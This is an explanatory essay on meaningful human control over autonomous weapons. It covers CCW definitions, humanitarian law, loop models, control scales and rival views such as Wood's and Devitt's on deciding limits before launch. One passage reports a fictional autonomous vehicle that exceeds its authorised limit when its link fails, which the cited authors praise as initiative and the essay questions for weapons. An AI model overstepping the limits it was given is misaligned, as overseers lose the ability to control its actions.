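# Meaningful human control over weapons: from the power to stop a weapon to informed approval by several disciplines

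## Weapons that choose targets, and the demand for human control

An autonomous weapon is one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its operator. Navies have had such guns since 1980, mostly to shoot down missiles at sea, and for decades hardly anyone objected. Machine learning and better sensors now let engineers build weapons that search for a much wider range of targets, including in places where civilians live. Most governments accept that people must keep control over these weapons. This demand is often called meaningful human control, a disputed standard that requires people to have enough real influence over a weapon's use of force, not just a nominal role.

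The dispute is over how much human influence is enough, and there are many positions. The least demanding requires a person to supervise the weapon and be able to stop it in time. The most demanding requires people from several disciplines to understand the weapon, the target and the likely effects, and to approve the attack before it begins.

### From finding a target to striking it

Armed forces usually select targets in stages. The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes the process in NATO doctrine as a gradual narrowing, in which staff repeatedly apply operational, legal and other criteria to a pool of candidates until a few remain and someone approves them for attack. Somebody or something has to find an object, identify it, track it, check that it is a lawful target, choose it over the alternatives, approve the strike, release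 the weapon and see what it hit.

With most weapons, people choose the target. Even a missile that steers itself goes after an object that its crew picked, and the US Department of Defense calls such weapons semi-autonomous. An autonomous weapon selects the specific object itself. Its operators give it a target profile, a description in sensor data of the kind of thing it should attack, and usually an area to search. The weapon compares what its sensors detect with the profile and attacks what matches. At launch, the operators know what kind of thing the weapon is supposed to strike and roughly where, but not which particular one it will strike.

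On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts in Geneva agreed by consensus on a description of these weapons. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss the subject. The description, which Sari quotes in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), covers any combination of weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, with lethal results, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The experts adopted it as part of a report, not a treaty.

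The wording on lethality came out of a long argument. Critics of the word "lethal" argued that lethality is an effect of using a weapon, not a feature of the weapon. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, the chair's 2025 draft counted a weapon as lethal if it could kill a person, even if its users fired it only at objects. The adopted wording also depends on what a weapon can do, so it probably covers a naval gun that could hit a crewed aircraft, even if the gun fires only at missiles.

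Sari complains that the adopted text leaves the boundaries of a weapon system unclear. In a network, one sensor may spot a candidate, a second system may confirm it and a third may fire, and the roles can change from one engagement to the next, so nobody can say in advance which pieces make up "the weapon". For human control, though, the main question the text leaves open is what it means to select a target. Suppose an operator tells a weapon to destroy tanks in a certain valley, and it finds one. If selection includes the operator's choice of "tanks in this valley", then person and machine selected the tank together, and selection is never fully automatic. If selection means only finding this particular tank, the machine did it alone, but, as Sari notes, that reading leaves out everything the operator contributed. An earlier draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025), included a sentence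 that still counted a weapon as autonomous when a human set the parameters of its targets. That sentence helps to decide which weapons are autonomous, but not whether setting the parameters amounts to control.

### What the law asks of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to an attack whatever weapon the attacker uses. Three of its rules matter most here. The rule of distinction allows attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be legally protected.

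The order in which these rules apply causes a problem for autonomous weapons. Proportionality applies only once the attacker has a military objective, so verification has to come first. A commander who has picked a particular bunker can do both before launch, but one who launches an autonomous weapon has only a category of target. According to Sari, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the operator must still complete verification before launch. Sari disagrees. He argues that verification means gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and linking all of that to one particular person or object, which cannot happen until the weapon has found something. If Sari is right, part of the legal check falls after the last human decision and is done either by the weapon's matching or not at all.

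How much this matters depends on the target. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. An officer who confirmed in the morning that the buses on a road were carrying troops knows little about the bus that a weapon encounters there in the afternoon. A warship or a missile does not change its status like this. For that reason, the ICRC wants states to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships, and to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

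### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officers use the image of a loop to describe a person's role in a weapon's operation. A person is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target until that person approves. A person is on the loop if the weapon engages by itself while that person watches and can veto what it is about to do. A person is out of the loop if they take no part once the weapon is active.

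Weapons of the last sort have apparently already killed people. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, recounts an attack near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine about two years earlier, in which a swarm of ten drones killed at least two soldiers. The drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the area that the operators chose. As a manufacturer, he has reasons to advertise what his drones can do.

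Three cases are useful for thinking about what the loop does and does not capture.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy developed, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. Once the crew has switched it on, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and fires at threats, then checks whether it has destroyed them, without operator input during the engagement. A sailor who watches it and can halt it is "on the loop". The gun sits on a ship, its usual targets are missiles and military aircraft, and civilians are seldom nearby. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), recommended a closer look at systems like the Phalanx because they automate so much and few people had worried about them.

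The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries, is a loitering munition that flies over a wide area, looks for a target and attacks it without a person approving that specific target. If a crew launches such a munition with the profile of an air-defence radar, they choose the type of target, the area and the moment of launch, but they don't see the radar it will hit or what stands next to it. Without a link to the munition, the crew is "out of the loop" after launch. With a video link and an abort command, they would be "on the loop", able to watch the munition and call off the attack. UNIDIR cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who asked why so few countries had deployed weapons like this when the technology was fairly easy to get.

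For the last case, suppose that a program searches surveillance data and lists two hundred buildings to bomb, and an officer approves or rejects each one before aircraft strike. This program is not an autonomous weapon. Sari classes such programs as decision-support systems, because they generate assessments and recommendations but do not themselves apply force. The officer is in the loop, so on paper this is the most controlled of the three cases. But if she has only a few moments for each building and sees little beyond the program's recommendation, she may have less influence over what gets bombed than the Phalanx crew has over what their gun shoots at.

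The weakness of the loop as a measure of human control is that it shows where a person is in the sequence but leaves out what that person knows or could realistically change.

### How "meaningful" entered the debate

By 2013, the US and Britain already had policies on human control of weapons. A US directive of November 2012 required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and British policy held that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. Such promises commit governments to little unless someone spells out what they involve. In 2013, Article 36, a small British organisation named after the treaty article that obliges states to review new weapons, published a commentary on the British policy. UNIDIR credits the group with coining the term "meaningful human control". Article 36 then brought the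 idea to the CCW in briefing papers for delegates. At the CCW's first expert meeting on the subject, in May 2014, many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion, while others thought it needed more work.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper that Heather Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, gives the fullest early statement of the reasoning. The paper starts from two premises. The first is that people broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it is time, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense.

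The premise that force without any human control is unacceptable describes what people think more than it argues for that view, but the description holds up well. Even Russia, which opposes new restrictions, said at a September 2026 preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that human control is important for compliance with IHL, though it added that each state should decide what form the control takes. The experts' report of that month also affirms the need for control and human judgement. But the premise excludes almost nothing, because somebody designed every weapon, loaded its target profile and launched it, just as somebody chose the field near Bakhmut. A government can accept the premise and still permit practically any weapon that exists.

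The premise about the button is the more demanding of the two. It rules out the easiest way to satisfy a rule on human control, which is to put a person in front of a screen and record the clicks. It also makes knowledge part of control. The officer with the list of two hundred buildings approves every strike, but she fails the test if she doesn't understand why each building is on the list. How often real overseers approve strikes without this understanding is an empirical question.

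The same premise has less clear implications for the ship's gun. Nobody on board studies each incoming missile before the gun fires. If control requires someone to understand each engagement as it happens, the Phalanx does not meet the requirement, and neither do many other weapons that few people want to ban. Scharre similarly objected in 2014 that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons did not meet one proposed set of minimum standards. If it is enough for the crew to understand the situation in advance, when they decide to switch the gun on in these waters against this kind of threat, the Phalanx meets the requirement. But the crew of the circling munition can then say that they also thought it through beforehand. The difference between the two cases depends on how much the crew could know at launch and how long that knowledge stays accurate, and neither premise settles those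 questions.

The word "meaningful" covers this gap. Roff and Moyes treat it mainly as a signal that people still need to define the concept together, and they often write just "human control". Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) also calls the phrase a placeholder and accepts that "sufficient", "adequate" or "necessary" could replace "meaningful". The group thinks the choice is not quite neutral, because "sufficient" suggests a minimum to meet, while "meaningful" arguably brings in wider concerns about human dignity. It does not ask for absolute control, since anyone who fires a weapon is already unsure exactly what will happen.

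An undefined word is useful in diplomacy. States that would never have agreed on a definition could agree that there was something to define, and UNIDIR pointed out that IHL already uses other terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". But people can mean very different things by the phrase, and UNIDIR listed several possibilities: that a human has enough time to intervene and override; that a human monitors the system and makes every critical decision, including the decision to attack a given target; or that designers have made the system so reliable and predictable that nobody needs to be in the loop for each attack.

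People also differ over what humans should control. Article 36 has always asked for control over individual attacks, not over weapons in general, but much depends on how large an attack can be. If a munition flies for hours and strikes several objects, a lawyer could call each strike an attack, or call the whole flight one attack so that a single decision at launch covers every strike. Article 36 warned in 2017 that autonomy would encourage people to stretch the meaning of "attack" in this way.

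By 2025 Article 36, the group that coined the phrase "meaningful human control", was putting less emphasis on it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the group told that year's talks in Geneva that the phrase was an "overarching shorthand" that needs more specific obligations on controlling the context in which people use a weapon and on how well they understand the weapon.

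## What makes control greater or smaller

In, on and out of the loop are rough labels, and engineers who study how people supervise machines use finer scales. Noel Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted one of these scales to weapons. Sharkey, a roboticist, wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that argues for limits on military robots. His scale has five levels, from the most human control to the least:

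1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program offers a list of targets, and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. A program selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program selects a target and starts the attack with no human part.

Sharkey calls level 1 the ideal, provided the commander knows the situation in the target area at the time of the attack, has time to think and can still call the attack off. He would accept level 2 if the person deliberates over the options. He worries about programs that rank their suggestions, because a person in a hurry tends to take the top one. He rejects the other three levels.

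Sharkey's reasons come from psychology. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slower, deliberate one, which stress or hurry easily disrupts. When people reason automatically, they jump to an answer and ignore the information they don't have. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks like a fighter until someone looks around and sees the wolf that is after his goats. At level 3, Sharkey expects automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to do nothing when it gives none, despite evidence that this is wrong. He cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings in which people used a computer to help them supervise Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators working at level 3 became significantly less accurate.

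Level 4 adds time pressure, and the strike now goes ahead if the person overseeing the weapon does nothing. This happens even if they still doubt whether the target is a civilian when time runs out, although IHL requires an attacker in doubt to presume that the target is a civilian. Sharkey blames this kind of rushed veto for two incidents early in the Iraq war, when American Patriot missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft and killed three airmen.

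Applied strictly, these verdicts would rule out the Phalanx, which fires unless a sailor stops it. They also depend on conditions that the scale doesn't measure. Sharkey's ideal commander has time, knowledge and a way to abort, but level 1 guarantees none of these, since an officer can choose every target herself and still be doing it late at night from an old photograph.

### What varies within a level

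A human decision can come seconds or hours before the strike, and it can cover one strike or many. Level 5 includes both a drone that hits the only vehicle in sight ten seconds after launch and one that searches for targets across a province all day. Rebecca Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, separates several aspects of an attack that people might control: why someone or something becomes a target, how the attacker uses force, who is harmed, and when and where the attack happens. The crew of a loitering munition decide why it will strike and roughly where, but not when it will strike or who else it will harm.

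Silence can also count as approval even when the screen seems to require a yes. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, opens an article for the Modern War Institute with an invented case. A drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and prompts its operators to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still thinking. With one second left, having received no answer, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. The request for permission makes this look like level 3, but because the drone could fire without an answer, the operator had only a veto, as at level 4, and may not have known that.

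What the person knows depends partly on how the machine presents its data. Trabucco suggests that an operator who reads "95 percent probability of enemy forces" may react differently from one whose screen stresses the 5 percent chance that the people are not enemies. The facts and the operator's place in the loop are the same in both cases.

Control also depends on who decides. Crootof points out that a commander who sets the rules of engagement, a commander who orders a particular attack and a soldier who carries it out each exercise a different kind of control. Adding people may add checks, or it may leave each person with a smaller part in the decision and a poorer understanding of the whole.

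Finally, control depends on whether a person is free to refuse. In *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher Kate Devitt (2023) argues that a commander whom others coerce or manipulate is not making the decision in the sense that responsibility requires. The same is true of a commander whose staff pass on only the facts that favour approval. Pressure from superiors can also make it hard for an overseer to reject a target even when she has the authority to do so. They may, for example, expect forty approvals by noon.

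The table compares the three running examples on all of these points. The entries on freedom to refuse are assumptions about a typical case.

| | Phalanx with a sailor watching | Loitering munition without a link | Officer with a list of 200 buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey's level | 4 | 5 | 3, or 2 if she picks freely from the list |
| When people decide | On switching the gun on, with a veto until it fires | At launch | Shortly before each strike |
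| What one decision covers | Every threat that arrives while the gun is on | Any matching target in the search area | One building |
| What silence means | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the person knows | The kind of threat and the surrounding waters, but little about each missile | The type of target and the area, but not the actual radar or its neighbours | Which building, but little beyond the program's recommendation |
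| Who decides | The ship's crew | The launch crew and whoever gave the order | One officer, working from other people's data and software |
| Freedom to refuse | Can halt the gun, at the risk of a hit on the ship | Can object before launch, but not afterwards | Can reject any building, if her superiors tolerate the delay |

The officer has the best position in several rows, but this gives her little control if she can't tell a good recommendation from a bad one. The sailor's position seems worse, but his limited knowledge of each missile rarely matters, because almost anything flying at a warship at that speed is a threat.

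Control can differ a great deal even within the same level. Adding a video link and an abort command moves the loitering munition up to level 4, next to the Phalanx. But the munition's operator may have to watch an unfamiliar landscape through a narrow camera for hours and notice the one bus that was not there at launch. In a working paper for the CCW, the ICRC (2019) wrote that such an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a mechanism for doing so. The sailor at the Phalanx probably has less time than the munition's operator. His veto window, the time between the moment he could notice an intended engagement and the last moment to stop it, may be a few seconds. If the Phalanx is still under better control, the reason has to be that its crew decided to switch it on in a setting they understood.

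Some researchers have tried to turn such factors into a single number. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a cyber weapon from 0 to 1 on how well the state that uses it understands it (U), can predict it (P), can override it (O), has time to intervene (T) and can audit it afterwards (A). The total is a weighted sum:

control = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

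In a weighted sum, a high score on one factor can make up for a low score on another. A weapon scores 0.50 if its operators can override it perfectly, have plenty of time and keep full records, but can neither understand nor predict it, even though nobody would know when to use the override. A weapon that its users understand and predict perfectly but can't override scores 0.70. Whether this ranking is right depends on the weights, which the paper offers only as illustrations because it found no published study that measured them. It therefore sets the pass mark at the lowest score that a weapon complying with IHL can have. A weapon below the mark must break the law, but one above it may also do so, so lawyers still have to look at each case.

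### A vague standard with a fixed floor

Crootof thinks states should leave the standard imprecise. In her view, a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves everything a weapon does clearly has meaningful control. A poorly trained person who presses a button whenever a red light comes on is clearly "merely a human rubber stamp", an overseer whose approval hardly depends on whether the recommendation is right. She expects states to work out the wide grey area between these extremes through practice, as they have with other broad principles. For example, states could agree that everyone has a right to life while still disagreeing about capital punishment.

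Weapons law already forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. This rule settles extreme cases and leaves people to argue in good faith about those in between. Campaigners argued that the rule covered anti-personnel landmines, and the United States replied that "smart" mines, which destroy or deactivate themselves, were not inherently unlawful.

Crootof argues that however states interpret human control, every attack must at least meet the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and no interpretation may sacrifice those rules to get more control. She has in mind conditions that ICRAC proposed in 2014 and that Sharkey's guidelines largely repeat, such as "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area" and a means of quickly suspending the attack. Soldiers have never had these for most projectiles, since nobody can call back a stone or a shell. Crootof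 gives the example of a commander who can attack a target with either a precision-guided munition or a piloted bomber. The munition may be more accurate, need less explosive and keep the attacker's own crew out of danger. A control rule that forced the commander to send the bomber could therefore kill more people on both sides.

That is a good argument against treating control as something to maximise, but it works because the example stipulates which option does less harm. In a real dispute, the two sides often disagree about which option does less harm, or about what the floor requires. For example, two states could disagree, as Sari and the ICRC do, about verification before launch, and both could sincerely claim to be above the floor.

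### Different control for different weapons

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, also of ICRAC, think it is a mistake to look for a single formula, because one strict enough to keep weapons from moving freely among civilians would also ban missile defences that hardly anyone objects to. Their paper, *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, starts instead from three jobs that human control has to do: prevent breaches of IHL when a machine fails, keep somebody accountable, and ensure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives.

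They then propose rules of the form "if the weapon and its use are like this, then people must exercise at least this level of control". The "if" part covers what the mission is, where it takes place and how the weapon works. The "then" part is a level from a slightly modified version of Sharkey's scale, in which level 4 no longer specifies a short time for the veto. By default, every weapon needs level 1 or 2. States can go lower only through exceptions that they agree internationally:

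- Level 3 may be enough for deliberate targeting, in which people have already chosen a known target during planning. It may also be enough for targets that turn up during an operation (dynamic targeting), if the setting is well structured and a person confirms that no civilians are there.
- Level 4 may be enough for defending sites or vehicles with people in them, as the Phalanx does.
- Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon harder to predict, and they push the requirement back up.
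- Level 5 is never enough.

The Phalanx passes this test and the unsupervised loitering munition fails. The officer's case is less clear. Her buildings don't move, and planners know where they are, so the attack resembles deliberate targeting, for which a final approval at level 3 may be enough. But Amoroso and Tamburrini allow level 3 because people have already chosen the targets during planning. In her case a program made the list, so her approval may be the only human judgement of those targets, and the exception should not cover her.

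The scheme explains better than Sharkey's verdicts why people tolerate some weapons and fear others. It is politically weak because its default would require a state that wants to field a new weapon at level 4 or 5 to persuade the others first. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) describes American policy as a "deliberate decision to permit" weapons that people program to make targeting "decisions". A government with that policy is unlikely to accept a ban on everything that states haven't expressly allowed. Because the scheme expresses its requirements in levels, it also still has the problem that a level can be met in form only. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to fix this with separate duties on training and design, including a duty to build weapons that can give operators understandable reasons for an action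 before carrying it out.

### Deciding before launch

All the positions so far treat a person's involvement near the moment of attack as the normal case. In March 2016 the Dutch government defended a different view. Its advisers had defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets with pre-programmed characteristics after people have decided to use it, and whose attack nobody can then stop. The government argued that because people program the characteristics and decide to deploy the weapon, they are in the "wider loop" of decision-making even if they can't intervene later.

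The GroenLinks party objected in parliament, saying the government should insist on control at least "on the loop", and called for a ban. The Dutch government replied that autonomous weapons are under meaningful human control if people use them responsibly, but that fully autonomous weapons are not, and it rejected those. Its advisers, the AIV and CAVV (2021), urged the country to call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and for regulation of semi-autonomous ones. The Dutch government (2022) responded with what it called a "recalibrated national position".

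Being in the wider loop is a very weak condition on its own, since the people who launched the drones near Bakhmut also met it. Amoroso and Tamburrini add that planning helps little with targets that nobody knew about at the time. Still, a serious argument for the Dutch view comes from how armed forces already work.

In *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Merel Ekelhof, whose research draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners, describes an ordinary bombing mission. An F-16 pilot has orders to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs. Before take-off, the pilot receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely damage to civilians, a recommendation on which weapons to use and where they should hit, and the weather forecast. The night is rainy and overcast, so the pilot will probably never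 see the compound. The pilot flies to within range, the computer suggests when to release the bomb, and the pilot presses the switch. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already checked and approved the target, and the pilot does not gather intelligence or do any legal analysis.

If control is judged by what the weapon's operator understands, this routine mission nearly fails. Ekelhof concludes that people have been looking for control in the wrong place. Armed forces distribute it among many people at different stages, some of whom approve a target before anyone has chosen a weapon. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, likewise objects that focusing on the weapon's technology neglects the human responsibility for deciding whether to use it.

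The example shows that an attack can be under human control even when the person who releases the weapon controls very little. But it depends on the staff having approved a specific compound at specific coordinates, not just a type of target, and autonomous weapons lack this feature. Armed forces do work this way, but that does not prove that the division of labour works well.

Trabucco looks for control earlier too, across the weapon's whole life cycle. Developers set the limits of what the software can do. Planners decide whether to use the weapon in a given setting, and using it in an empty stretch of sea is very different from using it in a city. Operators then supervise it through a screen that someone designed. In her drone case, she thinks that asking only about the operator places too little responsibility on the developers and the planner who authorised such strikes. She doesn't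 claim that the stages add up to meaningful control, and she is right to be cautious, because a developer can prevent whole classes of mistakes but can't know who will be in the street during a particular strike.

### Written instructions for a machine

Devitt proposes making the earlier decisions explicit. She borrows from medicine, where patients write advance care directives about the treatment they would want if they could no longer speak for themselves. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for the period when nobody can intervene. The commander would work through possible situations in simulation with lawyers, technical experts and others, which is in effect approval by several disciplines. They could slow down events too fast for people to follow and speed up those too slow to hold anyone's attention. The directive would then state the weapon's capabilities and weaknesses,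 the conditions of use, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and which records the machine must keep.

This answers one complaint about the wider loop, because it leaves a document that others can examine after an attack. Devitt acknowledges that the analogy has a weak point. Studies have often failed to link advance care directives to the outcomes that matter, since a patient's condition changes quickly and the conversations rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. She warns that people who plan for war should take that evidence seriously. She hopes that engineers can restrict a machine to functions that people can plan for, and that the machine will be unable to depart from the authorised actions.

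*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for a looser arrangement. It starts from mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose and limits of a task and subordinates decide how to carry it out. The paper argues that constant human control gives up the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy will try to cut. It proposes that the commander treat a machine much like a subordinate unit.

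Hepworth and colleagues give the fictional example of an unarmed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses a concealed route and orders the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way around adds 7 percent. The vehicle sends a request for guidance, but the message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the link returns. Hepworth and colleagues present the vehicle's action as the initiative that a good human subordinate would show.

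That seems right for an ambulance. For a weapon, it would remove most of the reassurance that advance limits provide, because the weapon could relax them when nobody could be asked. Advance limits can replace live oversight only if the machine can't relax them by itself. If a loitering munition found a promising target just outside its permitted area while the link was down, a commander who had relied on the boundary would want it to hold. Devitt's directive would keep the boundary in place, though the munition would miss some opportunities.

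### Wood's defence of weapons without live oversight

In *Autonomous and AI-Enabled Systems*, the philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends control before launch in detail. He argues that people can permissibly use some weapons that nobody can watch or stop. If control always required someone to oversee each attack as it happens, he says, the standard would amount to an undeclared ban on such weapons, and it would also rule out long-range artillery and anti-tank mines.

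Wood's case rests on how much people can settle in advance. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't reach a city fifty miles away. Other limits concern time and place. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon whose radar, acoustic and seismic sensors can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users should keep it away from building sites and farms, or send it out at night when the farmers are asleep. They can also choose the target profile, require several sensors to agree, and load a list of markings that the weapon must not attack. Each limit narrows what could happen. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood argues that people need to be in the "policy loop", where they set the rules, but not necessarily in the "firing loop", where the weapon carries them out.

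Wood then separates systems that extend a person's will from systems people offload it onto. A soldier who sends an anti-tank weapon into a particular map square, knowing its faults, has decided what he wants and what he is risking, whereas an analyst who approves a program's recommendations may never make up her mind. So Wood would worry more about the officer with the two hundred buildings than about some weapons at the bottom of Sharkey's scale. He accepts that good design and training can keep such programs from replacing people's judgement.

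Wood assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapons well, and he excludes weapons that go on learning in the field. He also sometimes requires very little for control. He says that a man who fires blindly into the air still has meaningful control over his gun and is merely using it criminally. Elsewhere, he ties control to being able to reasonably foresee the results, which the man with the gun can't do. If the blind shot counts as controlled, knowing that a weapon is under control tells us very little about whether an attack is acceptable. Only the stricter version, which requires foresight, could serve as a standard.

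### When things change after launch

Foresight can become outdated when civilians arrive or soldiers surrender. Wood replies to this objection that the same is true of every weapon, since circumstances can change while a bullet is in the air. People control what they set in motion, but they never control the whole outcome. A grenadier who throws a grenade into a building full of enemy fighters controls the grenade, even if a civilian turns out to be hiding inside.

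A simple calculation tests this reply. Suppose that civilians enter an area at random, on average λ times an hour. The chance that at least one arrives within t hours of the last human check is 1 − e^(−λt). In a remote area with one arrival every ten hours, the chance is below 0.1 percent for a weapon that strikes after thirty seconds and about 45 percent for one that strikes after six hours. On a road with ten arrivals an hour, the chance is 8 percent after only thirty seconds. An arrival doesn't necessarily lead to a casualty, and real traffic is not random, but the risk clearly differs between bullets and loitering munitions. Wood accepts the general point, saying that precautions will probably have to become more extensive as the gap in time and distance grows.

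His comparison with mines supports his case less than it seems to. The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons* explains that people define the signatures that naval and anti-tank mines respond to, but the mines then select and engage targets without operators. Mines are therefore a good precedent for weapons outside the loop. They also show what can go wrong when a weapon outlasts the knowledge of the people who placed it, which is one reason the "smart" mines in Crootof's example switch themselves off.

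The harder part of the objection is legal. Nobody can call off a weapon that has no link to an operator, even when the rule of precautions would require it. Defenders of such weapons can answer that the law requires only what is feasible, and that recalling a shell has never been feasible. Critics can reply that the attacker made recall infeasible by choosing that weapon. I expect both sides to agree about a thirty-second flight over open sea. They disagree about a long search on land, where an operator watching over a link might have noticed the change.

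### Who is responsible for the outcome

Suppose a loitering munition with no communications link to its operator has been searching for three hours when an ambulance parks beside an enemy radar. The munition hits the radar and kills the ambulance crew.

Wood would attribute the result to the people who launched the weapon, but whether they deserve blame depends on what they could have foreseen. They took a reckless risk if the radar stood near a busy road, but may only have had bad luck if it stood in a desert. Devitt would look for the commander who signed the directive and ask whether that person was free to refuse, understood the situation and was capable of judging it. If staff had hidden the road from the commander, the signature would not be enough to make the commander blameworthy.

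Responsibility is harder to assign when more people share the work. Amoroso and Tamburrini fear that everyone from the programmer to the commander will excuse themselves by citing their limited role and the machine's complexity. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the military unit accountable through its existing rules and discipline. This may help an army correct its mistakes, but it is less useful to criminal courts, which try individuals.

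Putting a live overseer in the loop can place the blame unfairly on that person, even though it seems to solve this problem by ensuring that someone approved the attack. Crootof suspects that her button-pusher is there to be a scapegoat. Devitt similarly describes a "cooked apple", a sane and decent soldier who takes the blame for a complex system although he no longer really understood what was happening. If the officer with the list approves a hospital as a target because the program labelled it a barracks and she had ten seconds to decide, the people who set her pace and gave her that screen are more responsible than she is.

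Crootof also denies that better control would close the gap in criminal law. An informed, well-trained operator could launch a thoroughly tested weapon that then does something unexpected and seriously violates IHL. On her reading, international criminal law punishes only wilful acts, and nobody here acted wilfully. She proposes a separate system of "war torts" that would make states liable for serious violations by their autonomous weapons and allow victims to be compensated. The ambulance crew's families would then have a claim against the state even if no court could convict anyone. A rich state might treat such payments as a cost of war, so commanders who knew about the road and launched anyway would still need to face the threat of prosecution.

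## The minimal reading: a person who can stop the weapon

On the minimal reading, people have meaningful control over a weapon if someone supervises it and can stop it in time. Such a person is "on the loop", an arrangement that *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) calls supervised autonomous operation.

"Can stop it in time" already assumes a good deal:

- The overseer sees what the weapon is about to do, not just what it has done.
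- The link between her controls and the weapon works.
- She has enough time to notice a mistake and act on it.
- She can stop the weapon without causing a worse disaster.

She also has to know when to stop it, which no button can teach her.

The condition about stopping safely is easy to overlook. An attacker who halts a loitering munition usually loses only a target, but a sailor who halts his ship's gun while a missile approaches may lose the ship. Suppose the missile would kill fifty sailors, but the object on the radar might instead be a friendly aircraft with two people on board. If the gun never misses and the sailor values every life equally, he should halt it only if 2p > 50(1 − p), where p is the probability that the object is the aircraft. With these invented numbers, he has to be more than 96 percent sure that it is the aircraft. A sailor who never uses his veto may therefore be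 reasoning well, so a record without vetoes doesn't show that he lacks control.

Armed forces have sometimes settled for less than the minimal reading. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked for more than 35 years with the Patriot, an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that American air defences long operated under a rule of "positive human control" that nobody clearly defined. Officials considered the rule satisfied even when there was little more than a "warm body" at the console. A person who can't see, reach or stop the weapon in time doesn't meet even the minimal reading.

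### The argument for supervision

Hardly anyone defends the minimal reading for every weapon, but the states that operate the Phalanx accept it in practice for defence against missiles. The directive that the US Department of Defense used until 2023 let supervised autonomous weapons defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), the newer version exempts such weapons from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need. It extends the exemption to weapons that defend drones and robotic vehicles, which carry no crew.

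The argument for this position begins with speed, because a volley of missiles can arrive faster than people can approve shots one by one. Armed Forces Journal's *Appropriate autonomy* gives this as the reason the Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis system have fully autonomous modes. Even Hawley, a persistent critic of how the army used the Patriot, thinks that a large ballistic missile attack could overwhelm operators, and that people who trust the machine too little can also interfere with it.

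Another premise is that autonomy reduces the number of people needed to operate weapons. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, by van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023) of the Dutch research organisation TNO, lists large numbers of robots among the reasons armed forces want autonomy, since steering each one remotely would take too many people. If one person can watch several weapons, an armed force can field more of them.

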